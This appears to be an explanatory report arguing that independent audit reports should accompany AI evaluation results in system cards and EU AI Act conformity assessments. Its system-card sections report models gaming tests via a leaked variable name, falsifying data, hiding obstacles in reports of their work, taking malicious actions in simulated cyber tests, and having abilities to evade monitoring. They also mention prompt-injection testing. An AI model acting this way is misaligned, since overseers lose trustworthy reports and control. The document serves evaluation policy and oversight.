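# Requiring audit reports on AI evaluations in system cards and conformity assessments

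## System cards, conformity assessments and audits: the basic ideas

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI model or system does under stated conditions. A simple one puts a few hundred questions to a model and counts the right answers. Developers use evaluations to guide their own work, but outsiders also rely on the results in system cards and conformity assessments. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model or system to report its tests, safeguards and known limits. Conformity assessments are part of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses the system. "High-risk" is the Act's category for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. A provider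 is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

People who consult these records usually have a practical decision to make. A clinic considering a chatbot, for example, cares about test scores only as far as they are relevant to its own patients and staff. Under the Act, the clinic would be a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It needs a deployment claim it can rely on. A deployment claim is a statement that the system is fit, safe or accurate enough for a named use, by named users, under named conditions.

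### Four documents

| Document | Who writes it | What it is about | Whom it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | One trained model: its intended uses, test results and limits | People deciding whether to use the model or build on it |
| System card | Usually the developer | A whole product, or a model together with its safeguards | Customers, researchers, regulators and the public |
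| Evaluation report | Whoever ran the test, inside or outside the company | One test: the question, the method and the result | Readers who want to check or repeat the test |
| Audit report | A reviewer independent of the developer | The step from a set of evaluations to the deployment claims | Anyone who has to decide whether to rely on those claims |

The model card came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers release every trained model with a record of one or two pages. Buyers at the time had little information by which to judge a model. Researchers had shown that commercial face-recognition products made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after the products were in use. The proposed card would list the developer's intended uses and users,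 give test results separately for different groups of people, and name uses that were out of scope. One sample warning reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). So the model card already connected test results with use, and the developer made that connection.

A model is usually one part of a larger system, though. This matters most for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many systems. The AI Act regulates these models separately from high-risk systems. Meta (2022) gave the example of its image classifiers, which might help flag harmful posts in one system and choose posts to recommend in another. A card that covers only the classifier would not show that difference. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, therefore proposed "System Cards" to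 give an overview of a system's components, how they interact and what data they use.

Within weeks, "system card" had gained a second meaning. In *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) used it for the scorecard of a formal audit, which an internal or external auditor would fill in against 56 criteria. Developers adopted the name without the audit, so a system card today is the developer's own account, and its contents vary. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from the AI Research Center, contrasts OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which described a product that routes requests among several models, with Anthropic's cards, which cover a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it.

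This variation makes it hard for readers to tell what a developer does not know from what it has chosen to leave out. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, compared two of Meta's model cards. Meta listed its sources of training data with percentages for the first LLaMA model, but for LLaMA 2 it wrote only of a "new mix" of publicly available data.

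Evaluation reports are narrower, and a good one contains more than the score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends stating which decision the results should inform, who should use them and which uses to avoid.

"Audit" has the loosest meaning of these terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any formalised process of evaluating a model, and its survey of 20 reports on frontier systems includes the developers' own cards. The audit report under debate is more specifically an independent reviewer's written finding on which deployment claims a set of evaluations supports, which it does not, and why.

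### Conformity assessment, with a toy as the example

Conformity assessment is much older than AI regulation. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for it, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The definition does not specify who must demonstrate this. If the maker does, the activity is "first-party" and the resulting statement is a declaration. A large customer inspecting a supplier's goods would be the second party. If the work is done by a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user, the activity is "third-party" and the statement is a certification. Work by an outsider whom the maker controls, such as a hired consultant, is still first-party.

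Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), on toy safety, a manufacturer of baby's rattles has to assess the rattle's hazards before selling it, from chemicals and flammability to hygiene and small mechanical parts. The manufacturer checks the rattle itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover every relevant safety requirement. These are European technical standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and manufacturers who follow them are presumed to comply. If no such standards exist, or the manufacturer has followed them only in part, the rattle must be examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated for the purpose. In either case, the manufacturer puts on the CE mark and takes responsibility for it.

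Lawmakers intended self-assessment to be the route here because they considered the manufacturer, who knows the design and production in detail, "best placed" to carry out the whole procedure. The AI Act also uses harmonised standards and notified bodies. It calls self-assessment "internal control", meaning that the provider checks its own system without outside involvement. The provider keeps its design, risk and test records in a file called the technical documentation. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

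Lawmakers noted in the toy regulation that, under the previous directive, some new toys had met all the specific safety requirements when they went on sale but still turned out to endanger children. The regulation therefore keeps a general requirement that toys be safe when children use them in foreseeable ways, and authorities can act against an unsafe toy even if it meets all the specific requirements. Specific requirements for AI systems can presumably miss dangers too.

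### Testing, checking and judging

Suppose a company wants to sell a medical chatbot to clinics. It gives the chatbot 1,000 questions from a licensing exam for doctors, and the chatbot gets 920 right. This is a test in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which defines testing as determining a characteristic of something according to a procedure. The characteristic here is the chatbot's performance on those questions.

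Someone could then check whether the test happened as described. For example, they could check whether the version tested was the version on sale, whether the exam questions had leaked into the training data, and whether the company ran the test several times and published only the best result. ISO/IEC calls this verification, or "confirmation of truthfulness", and it can apply to existing results.

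Suppose the company's brochure says the chatbot is accurate enough to answer patients' questions without a nurse reading the replies. Rechecking the 920 answers won't settle whether that claim is justified, because the test measured performance on an exam and the claim is about patients. Judging which claims a result supports is a separate task. The nearest ISO/IEC term for it is validation, the confirmation that something is plausible "for a specific intended use or application", which the standard applies to claims about future use. Verification and validation both entered the standard's vocabulary only with the 2020 edition.

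These acts are easy to confuse because ISO/IEC allows a test's output to include opinions and interpretations, so a laboratory can move from a measurement to a judgment within one paragraph. The word "audit" adds to the confusion because, in ISO/IEC's sense, an auditor compares something with requirements set beforehand. If the only requirement is that the company test its chatbot and document the results, an auditor can find that the company complies without ever considering the brochure.

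An example from computer security shows that an accurate score may not support the claim based on it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines rules for spotting AI agents that hold more permissions than they need. One combination of five rules had an F1 of 0.654 on the pooled data (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and misses and false alarms both lower it). On the separate data sources, its F1 ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A trivial rule that flags every agent ranged from 0.154 to 0.763 because some sources contained more over-privileged agents than others. These numbers can all be correct, but the paper concludes that they do not show the five-rule combination will work in a new deployment. It also recommends allowing a verdict of "undecidable" that names the record that would have settled the claim, and someone judging the chatbot brochure might well need that option.

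### What a warrant is

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin supplied the standard terms for this gap in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) describes his scheme, in which an argument begins with a claim. A challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the arguer answers with data. The challenger may accept the data and still ask, "How do you get there?" The arguer then gives a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from that kind of data to that kind of claim.

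For the chatbot:

- **Claim:** the chatbot can answer patients' questions without a nurse reading the replies.
- **Data:** it got 920 of 1,000 exam questions right.
- **Warrant:** a system that does well on licensing-exam questions will generally answer patients' questions well.

The brochure omits the warrant, which looks doubtful once stated. An exam question presents the relevant facts in good order, but a worried patient may not. Toulmin's scheme allows for such doubts. Backing is support for the warrant, such as a study comparing chatbots' exam scores with the quality of their advice to real patients. A qualifier, such as "presumably", limits the claim's strength. A rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant fails, such as when a patient forgets to mention a drug.

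*Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) argues that a warrant is a rule of inference and has to be general, so the company would misread Toulmin if it treated the warrant as one more fact to add to its data. A critic can use this generality. If the exam rule licenses this company's brochure, it licenses the same brochure for every chatbot with a similar score, including any that has already given patients bad advice. Hitchcock also points out that several different rules could usually connect the same data to the same claim, so a critic should ask whether any of them is established rather than which one the arguer "really" assumed.

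Some argumentation theorists had objected that nobody can tell data and warrants apart in practice. Hitchcock tried to separate them in 50 arguments drawn at random from books in a university library and had no difficulty with 49. This result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to separate data from warrants in AI evaluations, but his sample came from books rather than test reports, and stating a warrant is much easier than establishing that it holds.

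*Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes a team that reports the results of a procedure for making a model fairer. Those results support a claim that the system is fair only if the procedure was reliable or appropriate, which the team has to argue separately. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines assumptions as claims that people assert as true without justification. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 and found that eight did not state their assumptions.

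Making the warrant explicit also allows answers other than yes and no. A reader can accept the evidence while questioning the warrant, or can narrow the claim, as *GroundWork* (2026) notes in its account of Toulmin. A reviewer might find that the exam result does not support unsupervised answers to patients but, along with some further tests, does support having the chatbot draft replies for a nurse to correct. That smaller statement would be a warranted claim: a deployment claim that the available evidence supports, with the limits within which it holds. ("Warranted deployment claim" is a descriptive phrase and has no settled legal meaning.)

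Toulmin also observed that warrants of the same form can rest on different kinds of backing. A statute backs his warrant that a person born in Bermuda will be British in the eyes of the law, while statistics back his warrant that a Saudi Arabian will be found to be a Muslim. A harmonised standard has legal backing, since a toy that meets it counts as compliant by law. The chatbot's warrant can only have statistical backing, because legislation cannot make exam scores predict good medical advice. A provider could therefore complete a conformity assessment correctly without showing that its system works as claimed in the clinic.

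Under internal control, the provider itself decides what to test, whether the test was sound and what the result shows. A developer writing a system card often does the same. Lawmakers' argument for trusting toy makers also applies to AI, since nobody else knows the system as well as its developer. But Staufer and colleagues point out that AI developers have a vested interest in favourable results. The dispute is over whether someone outside the company should judge what it can justifiably claim from the tests, and whether rules should require system cards and conformity assessments to include that person's written finding.

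## How system cards report evaluation results now

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published an account of its tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the same day. The card runs to about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers. It begins with the seven points OpenAI considers most important about the safety of the launch. It then covers tests on harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, health questions, factual errors and whether the model respects limits on what it may do. A long section after that assesses whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers many of the same topics.

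Anthropic and OpenAI both tie their results on catastrophic risks to decisions about release. Anthropic's finding about chemical and biological weapons, for example, determined which safeguards it put on Opus 5.5. Both companies report most other results as comparisons with earlier models, and readers have to work out what those results mean for a particular use. OpenAI drew no conclusion about release or use from Astra's health scores, for instance.

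### From biology tests to a release decision

Anthropic assesses catastrophic risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card, describes the policy's two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model is at CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and at CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

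Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The card's executive summary justifies this by comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already decided fell short of CB-2, partly because of weaknesses it considered disqualifying. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of those weaknesses, so Anthropic concluded that it could not stand in for scarce experts either.

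This reasoning is sound if the earlier decision was right. But Anthropic held its judgment of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so a finding based on that judgment is also uncertain. Anthropic did not repeat the qualifier in the summary's paragraph on Opus 5.5.

Some of the underlying evidence came out with the next card, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding task with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos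 5.2, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario. However, no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with only shallow relevance.

It isn't obvious how these numbers determine a level. The estimate of working days nearly doubled between the two models, but Anthropic's conclusion stayed the same, presumably because it gave more weight to the feasibility scores and the errors of judgment. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have met that threshold. Outsiders can therefore find the decision plausible, but they can't check whether Anthropic applied a rule.

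The graders scored the submissions, but Anthropic decided the level. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), lists Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. The system card's executive summary mentions external testing in support of its finding that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing Anthropic's own researchers, but the summary's paragraph on chemical and biological risks mentions no outside tester.

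Based on this finding, Anthropic is deploying Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards that it applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This amounts to a claim that, with these safeguards, the risk of misuse is low enough for general release. It is not a claim that biologists can rely on the model's answers. Poor judgment about which papers matter is reassuring when the concern is weapons, but a laboratory that wanted help with a literature review would consider it a defect.

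### OpenAI's numerical thresholds

OpenAI comes closer to giving the numbers that Mowshowitz asked for. Its policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set an "indicative threshold" for each, based on how well human experts do. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some questions, which makes it look less capable than it is, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct.

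| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors planted in published lab protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that only practitioners have (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors planted in unpublished lab protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as above the threshold and treats Astra as High as a precaution. Astra passes the threshold on the practitioners' test only because of the refusals, so the count depends on a scoring choice, though one that errs towards caution. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, left refused questions out when it tested Astra and reported 57.8% on what appears to be the same virology test. That makes three figures for Astra on this test, all well above the 31% threshold.

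The framework's Critical level covers helping experts create highly dangerous novel threats. For this level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model has to predict experimental results, and Astra reached none of the thresholds. In one test, Astra predicted how small changes to the human protein SHP2 affect its function. The model's best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. OpenAI believes the task can stand in for skills that would help someone design a pathogen, though it admits that predicting SHP2's behaviour is not itself a threat.

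In Toulmin's terms, OpenAI has stated its warrant here, while Anthropic's summary states its own only in part. The backing for OpenAI's warrant is weaker, since OpenAI calls it "difficult" to set a threshold for this test and chose a preliminary one after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Readers who distrust the conclusion can at least see where to object.

OpenAI also reports problems with its tests that an outside reviewer given only the scores would have missed. In one test, which OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that exactly one would, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". Astra scored 100% on a cybersecurity test of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen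 some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another from memory and used it to break in.

### A health score with no conclusion attached

The clinic from the earlier example would probably turn first to the card's health section. OpenAI tested Astra on HealthBench, a public evaluation of answers to health questions, and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' uses. The main result is Astra's score of 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, 4.2 points higher than the score of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

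The figure of 64.7 includes an adjustment. Graders award points when an answer meets criteria on a list, and a long answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at a corresponding rate. On HealthBench Professional, Astra ranks first among the five models in OpenAI's table with or without this length adjustment. On the original HealthBench, the adjustment reverses the order of Astra and GPT-5.5, an older model. Astra's raw score is lower, 56.9 to 58.4, but it wrote shorter answers, and its adjusted score is higher, 58.3 to 56.5. The adjustment seems reasonable, and OpenAI publishes both sets of scores, but the claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.5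 on HealthBench depends on accepting the adjustment.

The health section omits several things a clinic would want to know. OpenAI labels the model GPT-6 Astra without giving the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on an answer. It doesn't name the graders or state whether the safeguards that real users encounter were switched on. OpenAI states elsewhere in the card that it ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, and its tests for users under 18 with protections in place. The health section also has no pass mark.

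OpenAI also draws no conclusion about use. It introduces the tests with a general statement that chatbots can help consumers understand their health and help professionals deliver better care. None of the seven opening points mentions HealthBench. OpenAI does argue for taking HealthBench Professional seriously, on the grounds that improvements on it have been much more predictive of improvements on other tests in the company's internal work. But the clinic needs evidence that test results predict how patients will fare, and this argument only relates test results to each other.

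In this section of the system card, OpenAI only compares models, so it would be unfair to accuse it of overclaiming. This matters for the debate about audits because a reviewer checking deployment claims would find none there. Those claims would have to come from elsewhere, such as a clinic's plans or the brochure of a company that builds a medical product on Astra.

On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench scores to correct what it called a "misconfiguration" in the earlier tests. OpenAI didn't explain the misconfiguration or give the old scores in its notice, so readers can't tell how large the error was. It had already added a warning to the card's alignment section on 9 September, six days after people had started using the model. Alignment is roughly whether the model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI warned that an absence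 of observed failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An independent reviewer might have asked for this warning before publication.

### Outside testers, in the developer's summary

Findings from outside testers take up a small part of the Astra card. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 "prompt injections", which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% with 15 attempts at each scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card gives fewer than 300 words to SecureBio's results, a little over 200 to those of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and about 500 to the alignment findings of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. All of this is in OpenAI's text and in the third person ("Apollo believes"),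 and readers can't tell whether the testers approved the wording. None of these summaries mentions a longer report on Astra that readers could consult.

OpenAI did report unwelcome results, though. UK AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, including creating fake identities and trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs. UK AISI cautions that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and might behave differently in a real one.

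OpenAI doesn't mention this result in its seven opening points, where it describes Astra as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries" than its predecessor. The result and the description can both be accurate, since a model can improve and still do alarming things, but they would give a prospective user quite different impressions.

Apollo's result is the closest thing in the card to an audit finding. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction, because it had only three days for testing and Astra's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. OpenAI printed that conclusion, although a developer could easily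 present such results as proof of honesty.

But Apollo was judging its own test. UK AISI also limited its claims about monitorability, which is how easily people or software could detect misbehaviour by the model. It found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI itself found a substantial decrease in one form of monitorability, weighed this against its alignment tests, and said it was "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". This claim about deployment rests on the whole body of evidence, but no outsider quoted in the card's alignment and monitorability sections gives a view on whether the evidence supports it.

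When testers publish separately, readers can compare their findings with the developer's. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it is reassuring that its internal measures don't show AI producing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. A few days before Mowshowitz reviewed the Mythos 5.2 card in November, METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached a threshold for automated research. METR's central estimate is just under a doubling, so it doesn't refute Anthropic, but it gives critics a figure that Anthropic did not choose.

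### The November cards and Google's

The two companies' November cards follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. A test of the underlying model can therefore be relevant to both products, but whether its result applies to either depends on which safeguards were on during the test.

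*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decision that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally at the High level for AI self-improvement, which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had not reached. OpenAI also reported that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

Mowshowitz reads the similar alignment scores as bad news. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested, and he expects tests to become more misleading as this awareness grows, so an unchanged score would mean that developers are falling behind on alignment. Whether or not he is right, he is informally assessing what conclusion a score supports, without access to the unpublished data. The proposed audit report would include a formal assessment of the same question.

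Google has tended to publish less. *Claude Opus 4.5*, an older review on Mowshowitz's blog, contrasts a "brief overview" of the tests for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a 150-page card from Anthropic. It also criticizes both companies for withholding the results of tests they mentioned, and says Google did this more often. The comparison may not hold for Google's later cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the latter issued in September 2026.

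### How much is missing from published results

These cards come from the developers that write the most about their models. *Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 study discussed earlier for its advice on evaluation reports, looked more broadly. It examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can apply to different models). The study used a review of 52 papers on good evaluation practice and interviews with people who run or use evaluations to list what should accompany a published result. Software built for the study collects results from a shared repository, matches different names for the same model or test, and checks which items on the list are present.

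A benchmark's name alone may not identify what a score measures. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500. Similarly, OpenAI reports four variants of HealthBench, on which Astra's adjusted scores range from 36.6 to 95.5.

*Evaluation Cards* reports that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

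An entry missing a single setting counts towards the 96.5%, just as an empty one does. The 10.7% measures benchmarks against the researchers' own list, which they designed so that a partly completed record would still be useful. It also depends on what their software could extract, so a blank may mean that nobody published the detail or that it was published somewhere the software didn't search. The 98.2% depends on what 30 organisations had contributed to the collection, and the one party that reported a result was not necessarily the developer.

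Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. This is a fairer comparison than the overall figures, which mix different models and tests. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups of results. That is a reason to want a second organisation's results, but it doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong. Few results have a second report, and the ones that do may be unusual. Honest testers can also get different scores by using different settings, and nobody can tell whether that happened unless the settings are reported.

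Missing details prevent outsiders from checking a developer's conclusions, but they don't make those conclusions false. OpenAI's corrected HealthBench scores may be accurate even though the health section omits the reasoning effort, and Anthropic may be right about CB-2 whatever its summary leaves out. Supplying the details would let outsiders check the conclusions, but it wouldn't settle whether a clinic can rely on the model with its patients.

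## How EU conformity assessment uses test results

If a medical chatbot built on a model such as GPT-6 Astra counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the company that builds it will have to test it against thresholds fixed beforehand, keep signed reports of the tests, explain why its metrics suit the product, and tell clinics how accurate the chatbot is. Citing the model's system card won't be enough. These duties, which don't apply yet, come close to requiring a justified deployment claim. But for many high-risk systems, the provider alone will judge whether it has met them, and most of the evidence will stay private.

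### Which systems need an assessment, and from when

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical case. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires third-party assessment of the product. The chatbot would probably fall under Annex I, because EU law treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device and generally requires a notified body to assess it.

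The assessment depends heavily on the system's intended purpose. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this to include what the provider states in its instructions, its technical documentation and its "promotional or sales materials and statements". A company that advertises unsupervised answers to patients therefore shouldn't be able to assess its chatbot only as a tool for drafting replies.

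A provider can also avoid the high-risk rules by giving its system a narrower intended purpose. According to Mondaq's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. Employers may well use a general chatbot to sort job applications, but that alone wouldn't make the chatbot's developer the provider of a high-risk system.

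*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing the standards and setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one lawful sale by that date also exempts later copies of the same model. A vendor could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and continue for years without an assessment, though few AI products stay unchanged that long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

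The rules for products may also become lighter before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that providers can skip overlapping requirements, possibly including those on testing and accuracy. The EU's amending regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's procedure, and the Commission has to write matching requirements into machinery law instead.

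### Testing against thresholds fixed in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including by testing. The provider must test the system before selling it, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. If it set the thresholds after seeing the results, it could always choose ones that the system met.

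Suppose the chatbot company decides that its product must recognise at least 98% of messages that describe an emergency. It then tests the chatbot on 1,000 such messages, and the chatbot recognises 985, or 98.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 97.5% to 99.1%, so the company can't rule out that the true rate is below 98%. Article 9 doesn't set the threshold or specify whether the score itself or the lower end of the interval has to meet it. The company could choose 90% and pass easily, but it would have to defend 90% as suitable for the purpose and the remaining risk as acceptable.

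Providers may also test in real-world conditions, following a plan that describes the methods, population and duration. The Act originally allowed this only for Annex III systems, except in supervised programmes called regulatory sandboxes. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to most Annex I products, including medical devices, so the chatbot company could try its product with real patients before the sale, subject to safeguards and medical-device law. Such a trial would give far better evidence than an exam, but the AI Act doesn't require it.

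### The technical file

The provider gathers its evidence in the technical documentation, which has to be ready before the system goes on sale. The minimum contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, and those that bear on testing are:

- the intended purpose and the version of the system
- the main design choices, with the reasoning and assumptions behind them
- the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics
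- test logs and all test reports, which the responsible people have to date and sign
- the system's limits, its accuracy for specific groups, and the overall accuracy to expect for the intended purpose
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk
- a description of why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system

Because the Act requires "all" test reports, a company that ran a test five times and liked only the last result would also have to file the other four reports, and a reader could see the pattern. Each report must be signed, but the signer can be an employee. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, but the definition doesn't mention an outside tester, so "independent" seems to refer to the data rather than the tester.

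Annex IV mentions metrics but not the thresholds that Article 9 requires. The thresholds would presumably appear in the description of the risk-management system, which is also required.

Small and medium-sized companies may supply all this in a simplified way, and the EU's amending regulation extended the option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. Those that do must use a form provided by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept it. The list of elements stays the same, so the effect on test evidence will depend on how much detail the form requires.

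A company that builds on someone else's model may lack some of the evidence. The amended Article 25 requires it to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Under such an agreement, OpenAI's unpublished test records could reach a chatbot maker without appearing in a system card. If a company turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to share adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the system is not to be converted to high-risk use. The amendments added fines for breaching either duty.

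### Where the provider has to give reasons

Some items in the technical file are only records. A signed test report shows that someone ran a test and got a certain score. A file could hold hundreds of these reports without any explanation of what they show together.

Other items require at least part of an argument. In Toulmin's terms, the accuracy to expect for the intended purpose is a claim about use, the test reports are the data, and the description of why the metrics are appropriate is part of the warrant. Article 10 adds to the warrant by requiring that test data be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A thousand licensing-exam questions would hardly meet that requirement for a chatbot that answers patients. The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so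 an exam score alone wouldn't count as performance in the legal sense.

However, Annex IV doesn't require the provider to argue that a particular set of results supports the accuracy it expects in use, to state how strongly they support it, or to list claims that the results fail to support. A careful provider might do this anyway, since Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance, but a careless one could write only that accuracy is the usual metric in its field. The file would then contain a description of the metrics, and only a critical reader would notice how little it justified.

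### What the clinic receives

The clinic receives the instructions for use, not the technical file. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in these instructions, along with the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the provider must also state the level of accuracy that it tested for and that users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. Where appropriate, the provider must also report performance for specific groups of people.

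This is more useful than Astra's health scores. Proper instructions for the chatbot might state that it recognised 98.5% of emergencies in messages from adults writing in French or German, and that the company expects a lower rate for messages about small children. A clinic could compare this with its own patients. If many of them write in Arabic, the clinic would know the figure may not apply to them.

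The clinic still couldn't check the figure, because the provider doesn't have to attach its test reports to the instructions. The clinic also depends on the provider to foresee what might go wrong. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no numerical threshold. The Commission has to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, but in the meantime the provider decides what is appropriate, and a notified body may or may not review that decision.

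### Internal control

Providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, all except biometrics, use internal control, the procedure described in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

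The vendor of a hiring tool runs the tests, writes the file and then examines the file itself. Annex VI doesn't require a separate report on that examination. If the vendor believes that good results on old job applications predict good results on new ones, nobody has to challenge that belief before it sells the tool.

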